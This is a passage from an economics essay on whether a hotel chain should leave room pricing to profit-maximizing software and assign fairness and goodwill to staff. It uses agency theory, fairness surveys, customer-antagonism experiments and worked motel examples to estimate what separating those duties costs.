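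Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest widening the software's objective to include more of what the firm cares about. They ask whether the objective of a system that tags photographs on a social network should also include the network's size, its advertising revenue and bad publicity. A hotel could similarly add repeat bookings and reviews to its pricing software's objective. This would help with harm that eventually costs the hotel money, but not with unfair treatment that costs it nothing.

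### When an omission does serious damage

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which an incomplete objective is harmful. In its model, the principal cares about L attributes, and her utility, U, rises with each of them. A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits which combinations of attributes, s, are possible. C also rises with each attribute, so once the limit is reached, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute i has a lowest possible value, bᵢ. The software's objective depends on only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and the software raises this objective step by step until it is as high as the constraint allows.

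Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The objective includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose, for illustration, that these two start at 1 each and the other two at 7, and that none can fall below zero.

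| Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Software's objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| 7 each | 1 each | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the software improves the site, and designers who checked it then would conclude that it worked. By the end, raising the objective by 0.14 reduces total value by 1.86.

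By Theorem 1, if the process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the software could lower it a little to make room for raising an included attribute. This outcome may be tolerable if the lowest value isn't very low.

Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which the damage has no limit. First, for any level of utility u, the set of possible states at least that good must be compact. Loosely, this means that a large enough change in any direction leads to something either impossible or worse than u. Second, the lowest possible value of at least one omitted attribute must be low enough. Fully maximizing any continuous objective that rises with its J attributes will then eventually push utility down to u or below, for any u. Compactness is also necessary for this guarantee, because without it software could maximize some incomplete objective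 while utility kept returning to an acceptable level.

A hotel probably doesn't meet these conditions. The software in the model can trade any attribute for any other, but pricing software can only change prices. Above some price, guests stop booking and revenue falls, so the software stops there, and fair treatment need not reach its lowest possible level. The meta-review from NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), also records a concern about whether the results apply to current real-world settings. I think the theorem is better evidence that omissions can do harm than of how much harm they do in pricing.

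Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is to make the software leave unchanged any attributes its objective omits, so that any gain in the objective is a real gain. This is hard when a single price can change both revenue and fair treatment. The other is to update the objective often, each time including the attributes that matter most then. They can guarantee that this brings an improvement only if the software wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react. Hotels will struggle to meet the second condition, because prices change much faster than complaints and lawsuits about them arrive. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) places their paper among several that discuss limiting how powerfully a system optimizes.

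### The people who remain

Software also changes what it costs to motivate people. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) models a worker who chooses between high effort, which always produces a good result, and low effort, which does so with probability q. The firm sees only the result and can't pay less than zero. To get high effort, it has to pay at least (c_H − c_L)/(1 − q) for a good result, where c_H and c_L are the worker's costs of high and low effort. The paper assumes that AI reduces c_L more than c_H, because it mainly helps people reach an acceptable standard. This widens the gap between the two costs, so high effort becomes more expensive for the firm.

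Suppose a good result is worth $50 to the hotel, and careful work always achieves it while careless work achieves it half the time. Careful work costs the manager $20 and careless work $8, and her alternative to this job is worth nothing to her. To get careful work, the hotel has to pay her $24 for a good result, which leaves $26 for the hotel and $4 for her after the cost of her effort. Now the software cuts the cost of careless work to $2, since she can accept a price with one click. It cuts the cost of careful work only to $18, since deciding whether a price is fair is about as hard as before. The hotel would now have to pay $32 for careful work, leaving it $18. It keeps more, $23, if it pays her $2 to click and accepts bad results half the time. The software therefore leaves the hotel $3 worse off and the manager $4 worse off.

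A firm that foresaw this would not adopt the software. Fahn and colleagues reply that employees often use AI tools without permission, so firms have to adapt to them. That explanation doesn't fit a hotel, which chooses its own pricing software. But the hotel also gains revenue that the example leaves out, so it may come out ahead even as the manager's checks get worse. The effect is also weaker for a manager with good job offers elsewhere, because the hotel may already have to pay her enough to make careful work worthwhile. The evidence that AI helps most with merely acceptable work comes from writing, customer support and similar jobs, so applying it to pricing is a guess. It is a reasonable guess because a manager can accept the software's price with one click.

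Replacing one person can also weaken the motivation of the others. Cheng and colleagues model a team of three who work in sequence, each seeing whether the person before has made an effort. A worker who slacks expects those after him to slack too, which ruins the project and loses him his pay. Software works regardless, so people have less to lose by slacking, and the manager has to pay them more to keep them working. They find that she should never replace the middle worker, because the last worker learns of the first one's slacking through him. Pricing is a middle job, between the forecast and the front desk, but this finding may not apply to it. The model assumes that the software is no better at the job than a person and that workers can't tell whether a colleague is software, and neither assumption fits hotel pricing well.

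### Checks and hand-offs

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows why it can be a mistake to give each step to whoever does it best. In the paper's model, when AI does several steps in a row, a person checks only the last output, and the AI repeats the whole run until it succeeds.

In one example, a person would need 25, 6 and 8 units of time to do three steps by hand. Prompting and checking one AI attempt at each would take 25, 3.5 and 4 units, and the attempts would succeed with probabilities of 0.95, 0.3 and 0.9. If each step is assigned separately, the person should do the first two and AI the third, which takes an expected 25 + 6 + 4/0.9, or 35.4 units. If AI does all three in a row, the person spends only the last step's 4 units on each attempt, but all three steps must succeed, so the expected time is 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 units. AI should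 do the middle step even though it fails 70% of the time, because if a person did it, the first step would again need at least 25 units of the person's time.

In a hotel, the middle step might be deciding whether a price is fair. The saving depends on the person at the end noticing every failure. Someone who sees $260 on a screen may not realize anything went wrong, and then the software doesn't try again and the hotel publishes the price. So the model's case for long runs of AI work is weakest where results are hard to measure.

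Hand-offs are a separate cost, and in the model they occur between people. A worker's wage reflects every skill her job requires, so narrow jobs save on wages, but passing work from one person to the next takes time. Demirer and colleagues give an example of three tasks that need 3, 1 and 2 units of skill and take 1, 2 and 2 units of time. Without hand-offs, three specialists cost 9. If the hand-off takes 3 units of time after the first task and 0.5 after the second, they cost 18.5, and having one person do the first two tasks lowers the cost to 18. Similarly, professors wipe their own blackboards because handing the task to someone else would cost more than it saves. By analogy, a hotel that puts a separate person in charge of fairness adds hand-off time whenever she has to find out why the software raised a rate.

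Demirer and colleagues find that the steps people give to AI tend to be next to each other, in data on American occupations and in records of business processes. A language model supplied the order of steps for the occupations, and practitioners recorded it for the business processes. These findings support the argument about runs of steps, but the tests don't cover the argument about hand-offs.

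### Will firms automate whatever they can measure?

Catalini, Wu and Zhang (2025), in *What Gets Measured, AI Will Automate*, argue that many measurable tasks are at risk of automation, while judgment and handling uncertainty remain human advantages. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) hypothesizes that this is because standardized tasks are easier for people to specify, delegate to AI and check against what they asked for. Its estimates cover what managers expect AI to do rather than what happens to employment.

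The history of revenue management fits the claim quite well, but measurement can't be the whole explanation. Demirer and colleagues give examples showing that, because of the surrounding steps, a firm may automate a step that AI does badly or leave to people steps that AI does fairly well. In a workflow where two steps that AI does fairly well alternate with two that it does badly, the cheapest arrangement uses no AI, but if the two easier steps are side by side, AI does both.

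The claim is also only a prediction about what firms will do. A firm that automates the revenue part of pricing because it can measure revenue cannot be sure that anyone will do the rest of the job well.

### What is left of the case for separation

Much of the original argument still applies to the manager who remains. Software lets the owner take the revenue duty off her and pay her a flat salary, like teacher B. The owner wastes this opportunity by still paying her a bonus based on revenue per available room, because the bonus gives her a reason of her own to accept $260.

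Propositions 5 to 7 have no basis when the jobholder is software, because they depend on saving on risk and effort. The case for keeping fairness out of the software's job must instead be that fairness is hard to write into an objective and that there are few results to learn from. These are good reasons to make a person responsible for fairness, but they don't ensure that the person can do that job while the software sets the price.

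Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to give more freedom to an employee with strong incentives may even be backwards for software. They assume the danger is that the employee will pursue private business at work, and software has none. The more thoroughly software maximizes an objective that omits something important, the stronger the case for restricting it.

Making a person responsible for fairness protects guests only if the software's choices have little effect on fairness, or if that person can change the price. The owner can't tell from agency theory whether either condition holds at her hotel, so she has to find out how her prices affect her guests.

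## Listing the duties and grading how well each can be measured

Suppose the hotel near Los Angeles belongs to a chain of 40 similar hotels, and the chain's owner is deciding which pricing duties to give to software. She can start by writing down every duty that somebody performs when the chain sets a price, including those that appear in nobody's job description. Then she asks five questions about each:

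1. What number would show that someone had done this duty well?
2. How much does that number vary for unrelated reasons?
3. How long does she have to wait for it?
4. Can whoever holds the duty improve the number without doing the duty any better?
5. Does changing the room price change the result?

The first four answers determine the grade. A duty is measurable if its number arrives soon enough to correct the next few prices, isn't mostly due to chance, and is hard to fake. Otherwise it is hard to measure, and she should write down which test it failed, because the remedies differ. If nobody records the number, she can start recording it, but if it arrives two years late, she needs an earlier sign of trouble. The fifth answer identifies the duties that pricing software can damage, however well someone else performs them, and doesn't affect the grade.

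The size of the firm partly determines how noisy a number is. If complaints arrive independently, a monthly count typically varies by about its own square root. A hotel that averages four complaints a month will often get two or six, so the owner can't conclude much from a bad month. Her whole chain averages 160 a month, and that total typically varies by about 13, or 8%.

The fourth question is easy to skip for duties that look objective. Suppose a revenue manager forecasts that a hotel will sell 40 rooms, but bookings stall at 30. She can cut the price until ten more rooms sell. Her forecast then looks perfect, though the price cut may have lost the hotel money.

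### Eight duties at a hotel chain

The table applies the questions to the fictional chain. Another chain might answer some of them differently.

| Duty | Number | Noise | Delay | Can the holder manipulate it? | Does the price change the result? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Revenue per available room | Low | A day | Hardly | Yes | Measurable |
| Forecast accuracy | Gap between forecast and rooms sold | Low over many nights | A day | Yes, by steering the price | Yes | Measurable if someone else sets the price |
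| Correct publication | Share of displayed prices that match the approved price | Low | Hours | Hardly, if software checks every site | No | Measurable |
| Complaint handling | Share of complaints settled within a week | Moderate | Weeks | Yes, by not recording complaints | Partly, through the number of complaints | Measurable if someone else keeps the records |
| Goodwill of regular guests | Share who book again | Low across the chain | Two years or more | Hardly | Yes | Hard: late |
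| Equal treatment of customer groups | Gap between what different groups pay for the same room and night | Moderate | A day, once recorded | Yes, by choosing the comparison | Yes | Hard: not recorded |
| Conduct in an emergency | Share of rooms sold above the legal ceiling; treatment of evacuees | High, because emergencies are rare | A day for the ceiling, years for a lawsuit | Partly, by choosing the earlier price | Yes | Ceiling measurable, the rest hard |
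| Competition law | Rulings against the chain | Very high | Years | Partly, by hiding evidence | Partly, because how the chain arrived at the price also matters | Hard: late and rare |

Conduct in an emergency gets two grades because it covers two duties, keeping the price under the ceiling and treating customers decently. On the night of January 11, the chain could have compared its $260 price with the $220 ceiling without waiting for a lawsuit. But the owner may never find out whether the staff treated frightened families decently. When one row needs two grades, she should split it.

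Even the grade for revenue needs a caveat, because the chain knows what it earned last night but not whether another price would have earned more. Bray, Sanders and Stamatopoulos (2024), in *Observational price variation in scanner data cannot reproduce experimental price elasticities*, analyse an experiment in which a grocery retailer used 389,890 random prices for 409 products in 82 stores over 35 weeks. They conclude that the price changes in typical supermarket records are not enough to work out how strongly customers respond to price. Hotels may well have the same problem, since they tend to raise prices just when more people want rooms.

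### When the number comes two years late

Goodwill is the duty most people would call unmeasurable. Managers often say they avoid varying prices for fear of antagonizing customers, but there was no evidence that this antagonism cost a firm anything until Anderson and Simester tested it in *Price Stickiness and Customer Antagonism* (2010). They examined what customers do when they buy something and later see the same retailer selling it for less.

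Their main experiment was randomized, involved more than 50,000 customers and ran for 28 months. *Field Experiments in Marketing* (Simester, 2015) indicates that one of the two retailers they worked with ran a publishing catalogue and the other an apparel catalogue. For the main experiment, the retailer sent test catalogues with 86 products, 36 of them discounted. The discounts averaged 62% in one version and 34% in the other, according to an account quoted in *How to Anger Your Best Customers* (Roberto, 2012).

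Among customers who had earlier paid full price, those who received the deeper discounts placed 14.8% fewer orders over the 28 months, according to the jewellery trade magazine JCK. In the deep-discount group, 34% never ordered again, compared with 27.1% in the other group. Average revenue from the best customers, those who had bought most recently and at the highest prices, fell by more than $90. Anderson and Simester estimated the total lost profit at about $155,000. They found the same reaction at the second retailer. JCK reports that about 110,000 customers there received a catalogue with discounts averaging 45% just after Christmas, and orders fell by 4%.

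A loss of $155,000 across 50,000 customers is about $3 each, or 11 cents a month, which nobody watching daily sales would notice. This duty can be measured quite well, but it is hard to measure in time to correct the prices that did the damage, and that delay is a bigger obstacle than noise. With 355 customers in each group, a gap of 34% against 27.1% would already be twice its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. A hotel that takes 16 bookings a day gets those 710 customers in about 44 days. It would then have to wait to see who came back, perhaps longer than a catalogue retailer, since many guests visit a city only once a year. Software that changes its recommendations weekly would have changed them about 120 times in 28 months.

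*Time* suggested that some customers in the experiment may have taken the deep discounts as a sign of poor quality rather than felt cheated. Anderson and Simester say they ruled out alternative explanations, and the retailer lost the orders either way. A more serious challenge comes from *Price Variation Antagonism and Firm Pricing Policies*, which uses data from a firm that had tried several pricing schemes. With the average price held constant, demand was higher when prices varied more, and the paper concludes that antagonism "cannot be first order".

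The two findings are compatible. The second is a net effect, in which customers who enjoy hunting for bargains can outnumber those who resent having paid more, whereas Anderson and Simester looked for resentment where it was most likely. For the hotel chain, the late result could therefore be positive or negative, depending on its guests. *Long Run Effects of Promotion Depth on New versus Established Customers* (Anderson and Simester, 2004) reports an earlier experiment in which deeper discounts reduced later buying among established customers but increased it among first-time buyers.

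The harm in these experiments also came from a price cut. The hotel equivalent is a guest who books a room in November at $200 and sees it for $150 in January. Most worries about pricing software are about prices that are too high, but a price ceiling would not protect this guest. Anderson advised making discounts private and not emailing them to people who had just paid full price, JCK reported.

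Damage to customers' goodwill sometimes shows up late and all at once. In June 2011, after extensive news coverage of the price of cottage cheese in Israel, a Facebook event called for a boycott until a tub cost 5 shekels instead of about 7. Nearly 30,000 people joined within a day and more than 105,000 by the end of the month. Hendel, Lach and Spiegel (2017) report that the average price fell by 24% virtually overnight and was still well below its 2011 level six years later. In May, a dairy that judged its customers' goodwill by the previous month's sales could easily have concluded that it was strong.

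### Which price rises people call unfair

An owner who can't wait two years needs some earlier indication that guests will resent a price. The best-known source is Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986), in *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*. Between May 1984 and July 1985, they had interviewers telephone randomly chosen residents of Toronto and Vancouver, describe something a firm had done, and ask whether it was completely fair, acceptable, unfair or very unfair. When two questions differed only in one detail, nobody heard both. About 100 to 160 people answered each of these:

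| What the firm did | Share who called it unfair |
|---|---|
| A grocer paid 30 cents more for each head of lettuce and raised the price by 30 cents | 21% |
| A dealer stopped giving a $200 discount on a scarce car | 42% |
| A grocer with the only Red Delicious apples in town charged 25% extra, though they cost him no more than usual | 63% |
| A dealer charged $200 above list price for a scarce car | 71% |
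| A grocery chain charged 5% more in a town where it had no competitor | 76% |
| A hardware store raised snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm | 82% |
| A landlord added $40 to the rent on learning that the tenant's new job was close by | 91% |

Kahneman and colleagues explain the pattern with a principle they call dual entitlement. Customers feel entitled to the terms of a reference transaction, usually the most recent price or the going rate, and they accept that the firm is entitled to its usual profit. In their view, the firm may raise a price to protect that profit, but not because customers have suddenly become desperate. They don't always expect prices to fall with costs, though. When a factory's costs fell by $20 a table, 53% of respondents thought it acceptable for the factory to keep the whole saving.

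The hotel's price increase on January 11 closely resembles the snow shovel case. The store charged 33% more after a storm and the hotel 30% more during a fire, and neither had higher costs. Keeping to the legal ceiling of $220 might not have satisfied everyone, because people seem to object to the reason for a price rise more than to its size. When the interviewers changed the grocery chain's extra charge from 5% to 10% or 15%, the answers hardly changed. If the fires had added $15 a room to the hotel's costs, most of these respondents would probably have accepted $215.

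The owner can measure this by subtracting any rise in cost from the rise in price above what guests usually pay. On January 11 the result is $60 a room. She can calculate it before the guests check out, which is much faster than waiting to see whether they return.

This measure is rough, because the respondents were judging imaginary firms in two Canadian cities forty years ago, and what people say on the telephone may not match what they do. Kahneman and colleagues also stress that a reference price is what people regard as normal, not necessarily what is just, and that terms which first seem unfair can become normal. Guests who are used to hotel prices changing every day may therefore object less than the shovel buyers. Still, they quote an explanation from the resort trade for limiting prices at peak times: "If you gouge them at Christmas, they won't be back in March."

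Sellers can also manipulate the measure. More people condemned the car dealer for charging above list price than for dropping a discount, though the customer paid $200 more either way. A hotel could advertise a "standard rate" of $300 that almost nobody pays and present $260 as a bargain. The owner should therefore calculate the usual price from what guests actually paid.

### Mistaking a proxy for the duty

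A proxy is a number that usually moves with the result but isn't the result itself. Every hotel already has complaint counts, but they are a limited proxy for fair treatment because many guests seem to leave without complaining. Many of the customers in Anderson and Simester's experiment stopped buying. In the Canadian surveys, 68% of respondents said that if their drugstore raised its prices while its competitor was temporarily closed, they would switch to one five minutes further away. Customers who switch have no particular reason to complain first.

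Suppose 1,000 guests feel overcharged. Of these, 30 complain, and 69 who would have returned don't. The chain then starts giving front-desk staff a bonus for reducing complaints, so they stop mentioning the complaint form. Complaints fall by two-thirds, to 10, even though the chain treats guests no differently and still loses the same 69.

The owner can often spot this in advance by looking for an easy way to improve the number without making guests better off. If she finds one, she can keep the number as an early warning, but she shouldn't attach pay to it or put it in the software's objective. She can also check the warning against the late result once it arrives. If guests are no more likely to return to the hotels with fewer complaints, the complaint count is a poor measure of goodwill.

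A lack of complaints is also poor evidence of equal treatment. *Behavioral reactions to price discrimination* reports an experiment in which customers were less likely to buy when a seller charged them more than someone else, but price discrimination did not generally antagonize them. Most hotel guests don't know what the person in the next room paid. To check whether the chain charges everyone alike, the owner has to compare the prices directly.

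### Calling a duty unmeasurable because nobody has tried

The opposite mistake is to grade a duty as unmeasurable because the existing reports have no number for it. Customer antagonism was considered unmeasurable until Anderson and Simester measured it by mailing their catalogues. Shops can also go years without examining their sales promotions, even though any shop would say it could measure them. Simester describes a study of every discount that the American pharmacy chain CVS offered in 2003, which found that more than half lost money. The researchers then withheld promotions in 15 product categories at 400 stores for 13 weeks and showed that the company could raise its profits by over $50 million.

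At the hotel chain, equal treatment is probably the duty to try measuring first. The booking records already show which website each guest used, from which country, and what they paid. An analyst could compare prices for the same room and night, with the same cancellation terms, among people who booked on the same day. The records won't show some traits, such as a disability, but the chain can have pairs of test customers who differ only in that trait ask for the same room. If nobody does these checks, the owner will give the duty to a manager who can't tell whether she is performing it.

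Some duties will stay hard to measure even after an honest attempt. The clearest case at this chain is complying with competition law. A single lawsuit may cover all 40 hotels and take years, and the law may hold the chain responsible no matter who had the duty. The owner can pool complaints across hotels to get a larger sample, but has no similar way to get a larger sample of lawsuits.

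## Testing whether duties that share a price can be separated

The owner's list shows which duties the room price affects, but not how much she would lose by giving one of them to a person while software sets the price. That loss depends on how quickly the harm changes as the price changes, and she can estimate it with a fairly small experiment.

### A motel with one price

Suppose the chain also owns a roadside motel with 100 rooms. At a price of p dollars, the motel sells 100 − p rooms a night, and each occupied room costs it $20, mostly for cleaning. Its nightly profit is (p − 20)(100 − p) dollars. Guests think of $40 as the normal price. Above that, some feel cheated, and the owner values this harm at (p − 40)² dollars a night. At $40 or less, there is no harm.

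Software that maximizes profit charges $60. The motel sells 40 rooms and makes $1,600, but the harm comes to $400, so the night is worth $1,200 to the owner. If she counted the harm when choosing the price, she would charge $50. Profit would fall to $1,500 and harm to $100, so the night would be worth $1,400. (Software that maximized revenue would also choose $50 here, but only by luck. If the harm were twice as large, the best price would be about $47.)

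The software sets the wrong price because profit barely changes near its peak, while harm still changes with the price. Cutting the price from $60 to $58 costs the motel $4 in profit and avoids $76 of harm. So if raising the software's price slightly would increase harm, that price is already too high. If raising it would reduce harm, as it might when regular guests resent a discount they missed, the price is too low.

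### When separation costs nothing

Now suppose a rude receptionist does $400 of harm every night, whatever the price. Software would still charge $60, and so would an owner who counted the harm, because subtracting the same $400 from the profit at every price doesn't change which price is best. Separating the duties therefore doesn't make the price worse. The same would be true if the harm were $4,000, because what matters is whether the harm varies with the price. Publishing the price correctly is a duty of this kind, since showing the wrong price on a booking site is a mistake whether the right one is $50 or $60.

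A weaker condition, easily confused with this one, is that the price and the staff's effort affect harm independently. Suppose the motel has both problems, so that harm is (p − 40)² from the price plus $400 from rudeness. Staff can remove a share e of the rudeness at a cost of 400e² dollars. Their best choice is to remove half of it, which costs $100 and leaves $200 of harm from rudeness. This is true at any price, so they don't need to know the price to do their job well.

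But the software still charges $60 and doesn't count the $400 of harm that its price causes. The night is worth $900 instead of the $1,100 it would be worth at $50. That $200 loss is the same as before the motel had staff working on the problem.

Independence means that harm can be written as A(p) + B(e). Separating the duties loses nothing only if A(p) is also constant, at least over the prices the motel might charge. To check this, the owner should ask whether the software would choose another price if its objective included the harm. Asking her staff whether they need to know the price to do their work isn't enough, because they would truthfully say no even if A(p) varied.

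Economists have also used "separable" to mean something close to independence. Montgomery (1976), in *Separability and vanishing externalities*, discusses an influential argument by Otto Davis and Andrew Whinston about two firms that harm each other. Davis and Whinston thought that taxes or private bargaining would probably lead to the best outcome only if the harm left each firm's marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) unchanged. Montgomery considers even this too optimistic, and argues that the assumptions needed for taxes and bargaining to work properly rule out harm of this kind in any observable situation. Even if such harm did occur, somebody would have to tax it or bargain over it. So a firm that finds its duties "separable" in this sense still has to deal with the harm, perhaps with an internal charge, an amount deducted from the software's objective for the harm it causes.

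### Staff who repair what the price has done

At a real motel, the price and the staff's work are unlikely to be independent, because staff have more to put right when the motel overcharges its guests more. Suppose there is no rude receptionist, and staff use apologies, upgrades and small gifts to remove a share e of the harm the price causes, again at a cost of 400e² dollars. The remaining harm is (1 − e)(p − 40)².

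At a price of $60, each percentage point of the harm that staff remove is worth $4. Each further point costs more to remove than the last, and the cost reaches $4 when they have removed half the harm, so they stop there. They spend $100 to prevent $200 of harm, the night is worth $1,300, and nobody could do their job better given the price.

If one person chose the price and the staff's effort together, she would charge about $50.78 and have staff remove about 15% of a much smaller harm. The staff's effort would cost about $8, and the night would be worth about $1,407.

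| Who decides | Price | Profit before staff costs | Staff costs | Remaining harm | Value of the night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, with no staff | $60 | $1,600 | $0 | $400 | $1,200 |
| Software sets the price, staff repair the harm | $60 | $1,600 | $100 | $200 | $1,300 |
| The owner counts harm in the price, with no staff | $50 | $1,500 | $0 | $100 | $1,400 |
| One person decides price and repairs together | $50.78 | $1,515.10 | $8.50 | $99.40 | $1,407.20 |

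Most of the $100 is spent repairing harm that a lower price would have avoided. The motel would do better to charge $50 and employ nobody to repair harm than to charge $60 and have excellent staff repairing it. The staff's results could also mislead the owner. The staff prevent $200 of harm a night when the duties are separated and about $17 when one person decides everything, so they look about twelve times as useful under the worse arrangement.

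This depends on repairs being expensive. If removing a share e of the harm cost only 40e², staff at the $60 motel would remove all of it for $40, and the night would be worth $1,560. Changing the price to $59 or $61 wouldn't improve on that, because repairs would still remove all the harm at the same cost, so separating the duties would again lose nothing. A hotel can probably remove all the harm from a mistaken minibar charge at low cost, but it can't do this for a guest who leaves without saying anything, because staff don't know there is anything to repair.

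### Estimating the loss from small price changes

The owner of a real motel doesn't know the formula for harm, but she can learn most of what she needs by moving the price slightly. Suppose she charges $58, $60 or $62 on randomly chosen nights that are otherwise alike, with no staff making repairs:

| Price | Profit | Harm | Profit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $58 | $1,596 | $324 | $1,272 |
| $60 | $1,600 | $400 | $1,200 |
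| $62 | $1,596 | $484 | $1,112 |

Harm rises by $160 between $58 and $62, or $40 for each dollar added to the price. Since profit is flat around a price of $60, the first dollar she takes off gains her about $40. In the last column, going from $62 to $60 gains $44 a dollar and going from $60 to $58 gains $36, so the gain shrinks by about $4 with each dollar she takes off. It will run out after $10, at a price of $50, having averaged $20 a dollar, or $200 in total.

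In general, the loss from letting the software ignore the harm is roughly s²/2c. Here s is how fast the harm rises with price at the software's price, and c is how fast the gain from cutting the price shrinks as the price falls. In the example, the loss is 40²/(2 × 4), or $200 a night. Because s is squared, the loss is very small when the price has little effect on the harm. If the harm at every price were a tenth as large, the loss would be under $4 a night, rather than the $20 a proportional drop would give. An owner can reasonably separate duties that share a price if the price hardly affects one of them.

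The owner then has to compare the loss from separate decisions with the cost of making them together. With staff at work, a joint decision is worth $107 a night more than separate ones, which would pay for an hour of a manager's time. But no manager could do this for every price a hotel sets each day, so joint decisions are practical only for the nights when the most is at stake.

Those nights can be very different from the ones on which she runs her test. In this table, guests still think of $40 as normal, but the number who want a room changes:

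| Night | Rooms sold at price p | Software's price | Best price | Loss from separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 50 − p | $35 | $35 | $0 |
| Ordinary | 100 − p | $60 | $50 | $200 |
| Busy | 140 − p | $80 | $60 | $800 |

On a quiet night the software charges less than $40 anyway, and nobody feels cheated. An owner who tested only in the low season would conclude that the two duties were separable. That would be true in the low season, but she would lose $800 a night during a festival. January 11 at the chain's Los Angeles hotel was a more extreme case, and she shouldn't experiment on a night like that at all. Charging randomly chosen evacuees more to see how they reacted would be unfair and might be illegal.

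The method also misses harm that starts suddenly at a threshold. If the legal ceiling is $220, comparing $205 with $210 reveals no legal harm and doesn't show that $221 would be illegal. A price limit is a more natural remedy in this case, because the ceiling is written into the law and finding it doesn't require an experiment.

Measuring harm is the hardest part. She will often have to rely on an early sign, such as the part of a price rise that costs don't explain. If that sign depends directly on the price, she is assuming that price affects harm. The surveys of Canadian shoppers make this assumption reasonable, but she should check it against repeat bookings. Choosing the nights at random also matters, because busy nights bring both higher prices and a crowded car park.

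### Two instruments are not enough

Governments have a similar problem when they pursue several goals with a few policies. Tobin (1989), in *On the Theory of Macroeconomic Policy*, credits the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen with originating the subject. In Tinbergen's terms, a target is a result the government wants to reach, and an instrument is something it controls, such as a tax rate. The usual version of his rule is that a policymaker can reach a set of fixed targets if she has as many independent instruments as independent targets. In Tinbergen's own version, the number of equations must equal the number of unknown policy settings plus any other unknown quantities that aren't targets.

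Suppose the motel's owner wants a profit of exactly $1,500 before staff costs and no more than $50 of harm. She can't meet both targets with the price alone, because only prices of $50 and $70 give that profit, and the harm is $100 at $50 and $900 at $70. If she can also use staff as a second instrument, she can meet both targets by charging $50 and paying staff $100 to remove half the harm.

The rule assumes a policymaker who sets both instruments together, so it doesn't justify separating the duties by using the price for the software's target and staff effort for the manager's. If the software keeps the price at $60, staff have to remove seven-eighths of the harm to reach the same target, which costs $306 instead of $100. The rule also covers only whether the policymaker can reach her targets, not whether they are worth reaching. Even at a price of $50, she spends $100 to avoid $50 of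 harm.

The instruments must also be independent, meaning that they affect the targets in different proportions. Taxes and interest rates, for example, both work largely by raising or lowering total spending, so a government may not be able to use them to secure full employment and stable prices at the same time. A hotel may have the same problem if its revenue software sets the room rate and its guest-relations manager hands out discount vouchers. Both change what guests pay, so the software and the manager are closer to sharing one instrument than to having one each.

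### Whether anyone can undo the harm

The economist Milton Friedman defended a much larger separation of duties in 1970. He argued that executives should generally make as much money as possible for a company's owners, within the law and ethical custom, and that owners who want to do good can give away their own money. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) accept that executives should serve shareholders, but point out that shareholders care about more than money.

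Hart and Zingales think Friedman is right about charity. If a company gives away a dollar, its shareholders have a dollar less, and they could have given it away themselves. His argument fails when a company produces profit and damage together and individuals have no cheap way to undo the damage. Their example is Walmart selling high-capacity magazines of the kind used in mass shootings. Shareholders who worry about shootings could spend their share of the profit on campaigns for gun control, but it might be more efficient for Walmart not to sell the magazines.

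In their model, a company can choose a clean action, which does no damage, or a dirty one, which earns more but does damage worth d. A shareholder who gives the damage a weight of λ, between 0 and 1, votes for the clean action if λ is greater than the extra profit divided by d. In one example, the clean action earns $100, while the dirty one earns $150 and causes $60 of pollution, so the shareholder votes for clean if λ is above 50/60. If the pollution were only $50, the clean action would give up $50 of profit to prevent $50 of damage, just like a donation, and the company would have no reason to choose it on the shareholders' behalf.

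At the motel, charging $50 instead of $60 costs $100 in profit and avoids $300 of harm. Even if all the harm fell on guests, an owner choosing between these two prices would prefer $50 as long as she gave their interests more than a third of the weight she gave her own profit.

A refund afterwards would not fully make up for charging $60. If she surprises each of her 40 guests with $10 back, they have paid $50, but she has made only $1,200, compared with the $1,500 she would have made by charging $50 from the start. The refund doesn't bring back the ten people who would have taken a room at $50 but drove on when they saw $60. Even if it reduced the harm to $100, the night would be worth $1,100, which is less than if she had kept the money.

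Hart and Zingales also discuss Turing, a drug company that raised the price of its drug Daraprim fifty-fold. Its chief executive at the time, Martin Shkreli, claimed a duty to shareholders to maximize their financial return. Hart and Zingales think he misunderstood the law, since he could have refused to raise the price on the ground that the damage to Turing's reputation would be disastrous, as it turned out to be. A shareholder who disliked the increase could hardly have reversed its effects by giving away his dividends, because he would have had to find the affected patients.

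They take seriously the objection that an executive who may sacrifice profit for ethical concerns can also use those concerns as an excuse, because they are hard to quantify. A motel manager judged on profit minus a harm that only she estimates can likewise explain any bad month by her kindness to guests. If the software is judged only on profit, the owner can at least see whether it is doing that part well. The owner has to weigh this advantage of separation against the $107.

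An owner who leaves the price to software might also come to feel that the decision is no longer hers. Hart and Zingales assume that people take account of harm only when they feel responsible for the decision that causes it. They cite an experiment in which half of the participants preferred not to have to decide whether to share their winnings. Their paper doesn't test whether leaving a price to software has this effect, but if it does, anyone who could lower the price would be even less likely to consider the harm.

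### Moving the price to the other side

If software charges too much, the owner could instead let the manager responsible for fair treatment set the price. If that manager answers only for harm, she will ignore profit, as the software ignored harm, and charge $40. The motel then makes $1,200 and causes no harm, so the night is worth $1,200, the same as when software set the price with no staff.

Athey and Roberts (2001) study this connection between decisions and rewards in *Organizational design*. In their model, a firm has to choose who may decide on investments and how to reward effort it can't observe. It can't make these choices separately, because its only performance measures mix different influences together. A reward meant to encourage effort may therefore also affect which investments people choose.

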